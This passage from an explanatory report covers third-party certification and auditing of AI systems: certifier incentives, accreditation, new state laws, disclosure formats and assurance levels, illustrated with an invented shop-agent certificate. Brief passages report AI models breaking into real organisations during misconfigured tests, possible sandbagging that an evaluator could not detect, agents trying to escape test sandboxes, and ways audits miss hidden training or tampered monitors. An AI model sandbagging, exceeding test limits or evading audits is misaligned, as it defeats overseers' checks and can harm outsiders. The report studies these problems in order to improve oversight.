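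The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss the certifier bears. Suppose a company charges $50,000 to certify an agent, then earns a $30,000 commission for arranging an insurance policy with a $200,000 premium. It suspects that the agent is unsafe and will cause $600,000 of claims. If the company carries the whole risk, it loses $400,000 on the policy, far more than the $80,000 it earns in fees and commission. If other insurers carry 90% of the risk, it loses only $40,000 on the policy and still makes $40,000 overall. In this example, a false pass stops being profitable only when the company bears at least 20% of the risk. If a certifier sells insurance for others and bears none of the losses, the commission gives it another reason to pass the agent.

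Even a company that bears all the losses has different interests from a certificate's readers. It can make money from a risky agent by charging a higher premium or excluding the most likely claims, so an agent can be insurable without being safe. If AIUC sold Tarn a policy that excluded data leaks, the policy would give AIUC no financial reason to look for them.

The interests may also diverge after something goes wrong. Suppose a quarterly retest finds that Tarn's agent has been revealing shoppers' addresses, and the policy covers such leaks. The insurer wants Tarn to fix the leak quickly to prevent further claims. But publicly withdrawing the certificate would alert the shoppers already affected, who might then sue, so the insurer also has a reason to keep the leak quiet. LawAI's post raises a related doubt about whether insurers will reduce harm or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield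 their customers from liability.

Insurance is more likely to improve AIUC's judgement than to corrupt it if AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses and the policies cover the same failures as the certificate. Someone who wants to rely on an AIUC-1 certificate should ask whether both conditions hold and what share of applicants AIUC refuses. AIUC could also let an outside body choose certified agents at random, repeat some of AIUC's tests on them, and publish the results without needing AIUC's consent.

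## Supervising the certifiers

Random assignment, upfront fees and repeat tests only work if somebody makes the certifiers follow the rules. In most existing schemes, only an accreditor can do this. In 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws that give outside AI certifiers or auditors a role, and the UK began to organise AI assurance as a profession.

### What an accreditor checks and can take away

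ISO/IEC 42001 covers how Tarn manages its AI, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers how a certifier examines Tarn. ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in 2025 according to CEPA, adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

An accreditor decides whether a certifier meets these standards. The UK has one national accreditor, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), while the United States has several competing ones, including ANAB. CEPA reports that in January 2026 BSI became the first certifier UKAS accredited under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme.

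*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes accreditation as a check on competence, impartiality and consistency. The accreditor's assessors read the certifier's procedures, look at its auditors' qualifications, review files from past audits and accompany auditors on some visits. If they picked Tarn's file, they could ask whether the auditor understood AI agents, whether somebody else made the final decision, and whether the certifier had also advised Tarn on its management system, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids.

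Accreditors see only a sample of a certifier's work. Suppose a certifier does 150 audits a year and 15 are careless. An accreditor that watches three audits at random has about a 27% chance of seeing a careless one, and auditors take more care when somebody is watching. Reading 30 files would raise the chance of picking a careless audit to about 97%, but a careless auditor can still leave a tidy file. Accreditors don't normally repeat the audit itself, the way the engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat.

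An accreditor that finds serious faults can suspend, narrow or withdraw the certifier's accreditation. This does not directly cancel Tarn's certificate, but Tarn would probably have to move to another accredited certifier to keep the same backing. The accreditor has no power over Tarn, and it cannot stop the certifier from selling unaccredited certificates.

Certifiers pay their accreditors, so accreditors face the same conflict of interest that the previous section described for certifiers. The conflict is weaker in the UK, where a certifier that dislikes UKAS has no other national accreditor to turn to. Elsewhere, accreditors rely partly on inspecting one another.

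### How to check that a certificate is accredited

A buyer can check Tarn's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a few minutes:

1. Ask Tarn for the certificate itself, because a badge or registry entry may leave out the certifier and the scope.
2. Look for the accreditor's name or symbol. Without one, the certificate may be genuine, but no higher body stands behind it.
3. Find the certifier on the accreditor's own website, and confirm that its accreditation is current and includes ISO/IEC 42001. Many certifiers have been accredited for information security for years, which is a separate matter.
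4. Confirm with the certifier that the certificate is still valid, and compare the company name, scope and dates with what Tarn is selling.

UKAS offers a lookup service called CertCheck for British accreditation. The date of a certificate can matter. For example, a BSI certificate from 2025 would need to have been issued under another body's accreditation, because UKAS had not yet accredited BSI for this standard.

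The type of accreditation also has to match the claim. Accreditors use ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. A firm accredited to audit management systems has not shown its accreditor that it can attack an AI agent skillfully, so Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not extend to its work on AIUC-1.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state-approved class of AI certifier called an independent verification organisation. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how certifiers apply, what they must show and how it will suspend or remove them, so no certifier can truthfully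 claim the designation yet.

Companies, universities, non-profit bodies and individuals may apply. They propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges their expertise and independence. A designated certifier may accept a market-rate fee from the developer it assesses, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a bad product, but the certifier may still hope to be hired again next year, which was worth far more than a single fee in the earlier example.

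Developers don't have to use these certifiers. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Tarn could show a court its audit as evidence that it took care, but the shopper's lawyer could reply that the audit covered an older version of the agent.

CalMatters' bill database entry *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an earlier version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill passed without this liability shield, although AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed. Removing the shield makes a false pass less harmful to victims, but it also gives developers less reason to apply.

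The agency can suspend or remove a certifier for reasons that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Certifiers must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding. They may redact trade secrets, but must explain the redactions and keep the full document for five years.

AB 1405, which California enacted at the same time, uses a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit is one that examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Voluntary certification against ISO/IEC 42001 therefore seems to fall outside the rule, unless the same audit is also used to show legal compliance.

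An auditor can register without proving its competence. It supplies its contact details, any accreditations, the standards it uses and a description of its services of no more than 500 words, which the state publishes with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. Stricter rules apply after registration. The auditor may not evaluate work that it materially designed or carried out for the client, or assign anyone who held a responsible job at the client in the audited area within the past 12 months. Its report must list any matters it did not assess and any gaps in its access, and it must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

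Anyone can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules on independence instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

The duty to list gaps may be the most useful part of the two laws. But it applies to the report the client receives, and a client that shows buyers only a label can leave the gaps out.

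### Connecticut's pilot

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five private certifiers of AI models. This pilot scheme will run from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and propose measurable targets. The state then approves or rejects the whole programme. This comes close to the outcome certification that Papakonstantinou and colleagues want, although a private body sets the threshold for passing. Certifiers must also reassess a model after a material change to its training data or intended use, and require the developers they certify to take part openly.

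A certified developer can present its certification in its defense in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, but only if the certification covered the specific risk at issue. It cannot use the certification against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer that acted recklessly, misled its certifier or ignored a required correction is not meant to benefit.

These limits might prevent a company like Tarn from using its certificate in the lawsuit where it matters most. The pilot's stated purpose includes preventing harm to privacy, so a certifier could examine whether Tarn's agent leaks addresses. But a shopper who sues only over the loss of privacy has suffered neither a personal injury nor property damage in the ordinary sense.

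The sanction on certifiers is unusually direct. The state can withdraw approval if a certified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a material weakness in the certifier's methods. In the terms of Bolton and colleagues' model, the threat of withdrawal increases what a certifier stands to lose if it is exposed. Requiring a weakness in the methods as well as a harm also keeps the state from punishing a certifier for bad luck.

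Lawmakers have left little time to learn from the pilot. The department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the section takes effect, and will spend part of that time choosing certifiers. Serious but rare harms are unlikely to appear in such a short record. The department must also run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the act does not guarantee it extra money for supervision.

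Fathom, a non-profit that promotes state-approved certifiers, says that Virginia has also asked a state commission to study the idea.

### Whether the UK roadmap still stands

The UK, by contrast, has not created a legal category of AI certifier. In September 2025, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out plans to improve the quality of outside assurance firms. The government that published it has since left office, and the official website now labels it as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label does not mean the roadmap has been withdrawn, and work under it has continued.

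The roadmap considered three ways to raise quality. The government could support qualifications or a register for individual assurers, certification of particular processes such as bias audits, or accreditation of whole firms by UKAS. According to ICAEW, qualifications need training providers that hardly exist yet, process certification is expensive for small firms and may become outdated, and accreditation depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the roadmap's view that the market was too "nascent" for general requirements for certifying assurance firms. The government chose to begin with the profession.

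In June 2026 the UK government launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the founding members. The consortium has an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need, and map the information developers should give them. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* (2026), the industry association techUK calls these the building blocks of a future professional certification scheme.

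The work was still under way in September. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods was also late. ICAEW had expected applications to open in spring 2026, but techUK was still planning to discuss the fund's priorities as it opened.

For now, anyone in the UK may offer to certify an AI system. UKAS accreditation is optional, a certificate gives the developer no special legal protection, and an assurer that ignored the planned code would break no law. The government nonetheless hopes the market will grow substantially, estimating that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035, almost 19 times as much. In the consortium's launch announcement, however, techUK's director of technology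 spoke of six-fold growth over the next decade.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any of these schemes. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Those two states also make large developers disclose their safety practices, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that neither requires annual audits.

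The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises further rules on auditor access, keeping records and publishing results.

Making the audit mandatory prevents a developer with something to hide from opting out, which no voluntary scheme can do. But the developer still hires its auditor, so a mandate does not by itself stop it from looking for a lenient one. Because the audit concerns compliance, much of what it can establish is whether the developer has the required safety framework and follows it. This supports a claim about procedures, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, but provides little evidence of how often a model fails.

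| Arrangement | Who may certify or audit | Who approves them | What the developer gains | Main sanction | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that pass the accreditor's assessment | UKAS, ANAB or another accreditor | A more credible certificate | Certifier loses its accreditation | Operating |
| California SB 813 | Designated certifiers | Government Operations Agency | Evidence that a court may consider | Certifier loses its designation | Enacted; agency's rules due by January 2028 |
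| California AB 1405 | Any registered auditor | The same agency registers them without endorsing them | An audit report under stricter rules | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Enacted; compulsory registration from January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five certifiers | Department of Consumer Protection | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Certifier loses its approval | Enacted; starts October 2027 |
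| UK roadmap | Anyone | Nobody, unless the firm seeks UKAS accreditation | No special legal benefit | Loss of accreditation, if the firm has it | Code and skills framework in preparation |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | The developer hires it | Compliance with a legal duty | Penalties for the developer | Enacted; audits from January 2028 |

### What the frontier developers have promised

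In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that a visiting one misses, such as how a company handles an alarming test result before it has prepared an explanation. This access might eventually support a higher AI Assurance Level than current audits reach. But an embedded evaluator can still need the company's permission to speak, as METR did when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. The new arrangements will be much more credible if evaluators can publish adverse findings and cannot be removed by the company for doing so.

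Certifiers with long access to a company may come to share its outlook. This is a common worry about the resident examiners American bank supervisors have kept in the largest banks. Rotating certifiers regularly would reduce this risk, but each new one would need time to understand the company's systems.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

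Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which may be the appointment he meant. Reports up to early October described the companies' commitments, but no completed audit under the accord and no embedded evaluator at work.

### Competence includes running tests safely

An honest, independent evaluator can still do damage. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later paused external cyber evaluations, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

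Testing an AI agent can endanger outsiders in a way that crash-testing a car in a laboratory does not, because the agent may treat any computer it can reach as part of the test. Someone has to check the limits on what the agent can reach before the test begins, watch it while it runs, and be able to stop it. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't establish that a firm can do this, because the standard concerns audits of management systems. SB 813's reference to cybersecurity lapses is more relevant, but it lets the state act against a certifier only after a lapse has happened.

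Supervisors could test certifiers before giving them access to a dangerous model. Laboratories in other fields already take such tests, analysing samples whose contents the test organiser knows. For AI, the organiser could plant ten faults in a sealed practice system and require a certifier to find at least eight. If a good certifier finds each fault 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, and each search is independent, the good one passes 93% of the time and the poor one about 5%. The organiser could also add a fake exit to the practice system and check whether the certifier notices when the AI agent tries to leave.

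Testing certifiers on practice systems measures only their skill at finding known types of fault. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the digital-rights group CDT, points out that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which could be a suitable place to keep the practice systems.

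### An auditor of auditors and a standards board

Two kinds of public body could provide the missing supervision of AI certifiers. An audit standards board would decide how certifiers should test and report. An "auditor of auditors" would inspect certifiers' work and punish them when it is bad. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do both for audits of listed companies in the United States.

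California considered a similar approach in SB 813. The version analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for AI auditors, one covering compliance with state law and a more demanding one reflecting the best current safety practice. Lawmakers later removed the commission, so certifiers will propose their own methods, as they will in Connecticut.

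Without a standards board, two approved certifiers may measure different things under the same state designation, as ESG rating agencies do under the same headings. The argument against a board is that nobody yet knows which AI tests should be compulsory. A board that had required SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have needed a formal procedure to drop it once its faults became known.

A board could avoid much of this difficulty by standardizing what certifiers report before it standardizes test questions. Certifiers can already state the model version, the number of trials, the failures they excluded and the access they did not receive. Requiring these details would make certificates easier to compare without tying anyone to a test that might soon be obsolete.

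The auditor of auditors needs even less agreement. It can compare a certifier's report with the test logs, rerun some of the tests on a preserved copy of the system, and ask why two similar applicants received different verdicts. It could start with existing certifiers and would reveal carelessness that accreditors are likely to miss. It needs money that doesn't come from the certifiers it inspects, or at least that they cannot withhold. It should also publish its findings, since otherwise buyers would have to trust one more body they cannot check.

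### Does voluntary certification delay a binding law?

Critics of voluntary certification fear that it gives governments a reason to postpone binding rules. A minister can point to a growing market in certificates and say that companies are dealing with the problem. Companies that join early also help shape the criteria, which a later law may adopt, while the least careful developers never apply. The White House accord is a plausible example of certification delaying binding rules, since it offers outside audits without any legal duty to commission one.

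Defenders reply that a law needs trained auditors, tested methods and a supervisor that can tell good work from bad. Voluntary schemes can build these while legislators are still debating. Without them, binding rules can be delayed, as happened in the European Union, which adopted such rules for high-risk AI and then postponed some of the most demanding ones until 2027 and 2028. CEPA reports that the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the act appeared only in July 2026.

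The reply is right about what a law needs, but voluntary demand may not supply it because of the deadlock between certifiers and customers that the Certification Working Group described. A law with a fixed start date breaks that deadlock. Illinois signed its act about 18 months before the audits become compulsory, so an audit firm can hire now, knowing there will be clients in 2028. The danger is that the work outgrows the small supply of qualified people and rushed audits become reviews of paperwork.

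There is little direct evidence that voluntary schemes have delayed AI laws. Illinois passed a law requiring audits in the same year that California and Connecticut passed voluntary schemes, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. The critics could still be right, because nobody can observe the laws that states might have passed without certificates. Companies may also prefer one national law to what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork of state laws.

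A scheme's design probably matters more than whether it is voluntary. If a scheme keeps its failures secret, certifiers gain business but legislators learn very little. Connecticut's pilot has an end date, and the state must evaluate it and recommend legislation. A private scheme owner could make a similar commitment by publishing refusal rates, disagreements between certifiers and the cost of each examination. A legislature could then see which tests were ready to become compulsory and which developers had not taken part.

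## Publishing the result

A certifier can examine Tarn's customer-service agent carefully and still publish too little for a shop to rely on. A shop that sees only a logo learns only that Tarn passed something. To judge the certificate, the shop needs to know its date and scope, the version of the criteria used, the tests and their results, and any failures or exceptions. It also needs to know what access the certifier had, what payments were made, how much control the developer had over publication, and what would make the certificate invalid.

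### Why each disclosure matters

If a published result doesn't state its scope precisely, readers may apply a true finding to the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one form of this mistake, in which an auditor examines a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and readers take the result as a verdict on the whole company. A model can also become riskier when its developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, so the scope should include the settings and tools as well as the product's name.

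Readers need to know which version of the criteria the certifier used, because scheme owners change their criteria, as S&P did with its Islamic screen, and an applicant that passed the old version might fail the new one.

Reporting only a pass leaves out how close the result was and how much evidence supports it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If the pass mark were 80%, this model would pass, although its true success rate on similar questions might well be below 80%. A model with a true rate of 78% would pass such a test more than a third of the time. A score of 83% on 1,000 questions would have a narrower interval, about 80.5% to 85%, so the number of questions should appear beside the score.

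The certificate should also state who or what marked the answers. Evaluators often use another AI model for this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises them to check that model's marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

Readers can better judge what a certifier could have missed if they know what access it had. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR noted that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", so o3 could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. A reader who knows this will give a reassuring result less weight.

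Failures and exceptions include earlier attempts, faults the applicant repaired, requirements the certifier waived and tests it could not finish. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

A developer's veto over publication matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers see only the published reports and cannot tell whether the developer blocked others. Payment details should cover the fee, whether it depended on the result, and any other business between the two companies, so that readers can judge how much the certifier had to lose by refusing certification.

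The date matters because, as Fathom points out, a system that passed last month may behave differently today. An expiry date alone does not account for such changes, so Brundage and colleagues want each certification to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them no longer holds.

Developers have begun to accept part of this list. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and test harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These items all concern the testing, so a reader who worries about the certifier's independence also needs to know the terms on which the certifier is paid and can publish.

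### Audit Cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting form to address similar concerns. They reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and grouped the recommended disclosures into six fields. They then scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each field 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account or 2 for a comprehensive one.

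| Field | What the auditor should report | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise, accreditation, experience and perspective | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | System version, parts left out, risks considered, plans to repeat the evaluation, and changes that would make it obsolete | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Set-up, reasons for the choice of tests, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
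| Access and resources | Access to the system and its documents, time, staff and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, conflicts of interest, and confidentiality terms | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, how to report errors, definitions, and a plain summary | 1.10 |

Throughout the card, auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the work. The reports did fairly well on limits, with an average of 1.30, but scored only 0.56 on assumptions. For example, a certifier that tests Tarn's agent with invented conversations assumes that real shoppers behave much the same way, and readers can question that assumption only if they can see it.

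Only seven of the 20 reports described the auditors' access or resources, and none did so comprehensively. Only three covered the auditors' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three were all developers' own documents, and they mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison rather than the main audit team. The seven reports by outside evaluators and government institutes included none of this information, although independence is the main reason to use an outsider.

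None of the 20 reports said what would make its findings obsolete.

Secrecy cannot explain all the gaps. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so the company evidently could publish more than it sometimes did. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, and found that only two called for reports to describe the auditors' access and resources.

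The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could earn full marks for the item on review if it disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The sample is small, ends in early 2025, and consists of evaluation reports rather than certificates.

The full checklist has dozens of questions, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that answering them could burden small evaluators. They offer it as a flexible guide that auditors can work into an existing report. For a product like Tarn's, the certifier could complete the whole card for its files and put the answers that matter most to shops on the public certificate. The study's interviews with experts, including one who worked on policy in government and others who studied policy, suggested that policymakers have little time for technical reports and read them at a high level, which is another reason to provide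 a short version.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An Audit Card helps readers work out how much an audit can establish. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate this directly. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a higher level does not mean a safer company.

| Level | Access | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can miss | Duration and rough cost |
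|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Partial access to model internals; safety documents; samples of training logs; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
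| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, training data, computing records and relevant staff | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several teams | Nobody has found an unknown way round the checks or a flaw in the cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

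Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They also give an example of what an auditor could conclude at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had independently repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

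The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" classes METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks as one of the first audits at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the lowest of its four levels. It projected that AAL-2 would become workable by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. With large investments, it said, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but it described both dates as uncertain.

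The top two levels are not yet feasible because an auditor would have to establish that it had seen everything important. Proving that something does not exist is much harder than checking a document. An employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or the company could train another model without telling the auditor. Auditors might detect hidden training by accounting for all the company's computing power and looking for unexplained hours. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help.

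The auditor would also have to keep watching, since somebody can disable a safety feature almost instantly. Equipment that monitors every important change would need protection against tampering.

Both tasks require information that a company has good reasons to keep secret. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about a system without revealing the system. They still need too much computing power for routine use on large models. Researchers have also run tests inside secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

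The AALs suit leading developers better than they suit Tarn, because even the cheapest audit would cost several times the $50,000 certification fee in the earlier example. Brundage and colleagues also call their definitions preliminary sketches, so two auditors could claim AAL-2 after receiving different access. A certificate that states a level should therefore also describe the auditor's access. A scheme for ordinary products can omit the levels and still include their most useful feature, a plain statement of what the certifier took on trust.

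### Pass marks, grades and full reports

Suppose a scheme allows an agent to wrongly refuse at most 2% of valid refund requests. Tarn's agent wrongly refuses 1.9% and a rival's refuses 0.3%. With a simple pass mark, both companies get the same certificate. A shop can read it in seconds but cannot tell from it that Tarn's agent makes about six times as many mistakes. If Tarn could cut its rate to 0.5% by spending £60,000, the certificate would give it no reason to do so.

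The scheme could instead award a C for a rate of up to 2%, a B for up to 1% and an A for up to 0.5%. Tarn would then have a reason to improve, and the grades would still be easy to read. But a company could stop improving after reaching any of these boundaries, since a rate of 0.9% earns the same B as a rate of 0.6%.

Grades can also make luck look like a difference in quality. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that scores of 83 and 87 on a 100-question test may not show that one model is better, because the confidence intervals overlap. A grade boundary at 85 would still give these models different grades. Two models with true success rates of 85% would land on opposite sides of that boundary about half the time. With 100 questions and scores around 83, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so a scheme would need many more questions to sensibly set grades five points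 apart.

A full report loses the least information. Readers can see the actual rates and decide which failures matter to them. A jeweller might care most about refunds paid to thieves, and a pharmacy about leaked addresses. A single grade combines the two using weights chosen by someone else. Published rates also give Tarn a reason to keep improving after it has passed. But a small shop is unlikely to read 60 pages, and comparing five such reports could take days.

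If a certifier publishes exact scores and every tenth of a percentage point affects sales, companies will put more effort into doing well on the particular test, whether or not shoppers benefit. Brundage and colleagues discuss this risk under Goodhart's law, which holds that people who must meet a target tend to pursue the measure instead of the purpose behind it. Even if the questions are secret, a company can neglect anything the test leaves out.

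For most products, the best choice is probably to publish a pass with the test results and their margins of error, and to make the longer report available to anyone who needs it. Buyers in a hurry can use the pass, and more careful buyers can see how narrow it was. Grades make sense when buyers have to compare many products and the testing is thorough enough to distinguish one grade from the next.

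### What the certifier should keep back

Publishing some details would do harm. The prompts that tricked Tarn's agent would help thieves repeat the attack. Published test questions may end up in later models' training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Tarn also has legitimate trade secrets, such as the code that flags suspicious refunds.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends different versions of the report for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. For Tarn's agent, the public version could give the types of attack, the number of attempts and the results. A government institute or a supervisor of certifiers could see the attack methods and the test data. Tarn needs to see successful attacks to fix the weakness. But the certifier should keep similar attacks secret for the retest, to check whether Tarn has blocked only the prompts it saw.

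Someone also has to check that the public version is fair, because the company could otherwise quote the praise and leave out the reservations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board receive the full report and that the company publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is accurate. They suggest sending disputes about redaction to arbitration or, once one exists, to a standards body.

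Each redaction should come with a reason and the name of the party that asked for it. The summary should say whether any conclusion depends on the hidden material. If the certifier passed Tarn's agent because of a secret safeguard, a shop needs to know that it cannot check this part of the argument for itself.

A public register can reveal omissions that no single certificate would show. Brundage and colleagues imagine a live tracker with each company's stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent conclusions. A certification scheme could go further by opening an entry for a company as soon as it appoints a certifier. If no result appeared, readers would see that the company had started an assessment and could ask what happened.

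The register could also hold a digital fingerprint of the full confidential report. This is a short code computed from the file, and it would be different if anyone changed the file. A court or regulator that obtained the report years later could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it, but not that it was true.

Even with all this, a shop cannot confirm that a redacted passage deserved secrecy, that Tarn handed over all its logs or that there were no undisclosed payments. A second certifier with the same access could check the redactions and repeat the tests, but it would also depend on Tarn for the logs. Staufer and colleagues concede that their cards cannot guarantee honest answers, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. An investigator can at least test a statement that is specific and signed.

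### A one-page certificate for Tarn's agent

The certificate below is invented, as are the scheme, the model and the results. In this example, shops were already using Tarn's agent, so the certifier could examine real conversations.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Tarn's customer-service agent, version 4.2, in English, for UK online shops, with its order-lookup and refund tools |
| Not covered | Other languages, voice calls and the shops' own computer systems |
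| Underlying model | Larch 3, release of 12 May 2026, with the settings that Tarn filed with the certifier |
| Criteria | Shop Agent Criteria, version 2.1 |
| Refund limits | Passed. The payment program blocked all 200 attempts to refund more than £20 and stopped after 100 refunds in a day. |
| Refund decisions | Passed; the limit is 2%. The agent wrongly refused 24 of 2,000 valid requests from real shoppers, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.8%). Two people judged each request. |
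| Personal data | Passed; the criteria allow no failures. The agent revealed no addresses in 600 separately written attacks. Its failure rate against similar attacks could still be as high as 0.5%. |
| Access | The agent as shops use it, the payment code, the settings, and conversation logs for July and August 2026. No access to the model's internals. |
| Taken on trust | Tarn's statement that the logs are complete |
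| Failures and exceptions | Version 4.1 failed in June 2026 after revealing addresses in 3 of 600 attacks. Tarn repaired the lookup tool, and the certifier wrote new attacks for version 4.2. No exceptions. |
| Publication | Tarn could correct factual errors but could not block or delay this certificate. The certifier withheld the attack prompts for security. |
| Payment | Tarn paid the scheme £40,000 before testing. The scheme chose the certifier by lot. The certifier does no other business with Tarn. |
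| Dates | Tested 1 to 18 September 2026; issued 1 October 2026; expires 30 September 2027; retest due every three months |
| Ends early if | Tarn changes the underlying model, adds a tool or language, raises a refund limit or misses a retest |

Version 4.1 revealed an address in 0.5% of attacks. Even if Tarn's repair had done nothing, the agent would have had about a 5% chance of getting through 600 new attacks without a failure. The certified result is therefore good evidence that the repair worked, but a shop with especially sensitive customers might wait for the next retest.

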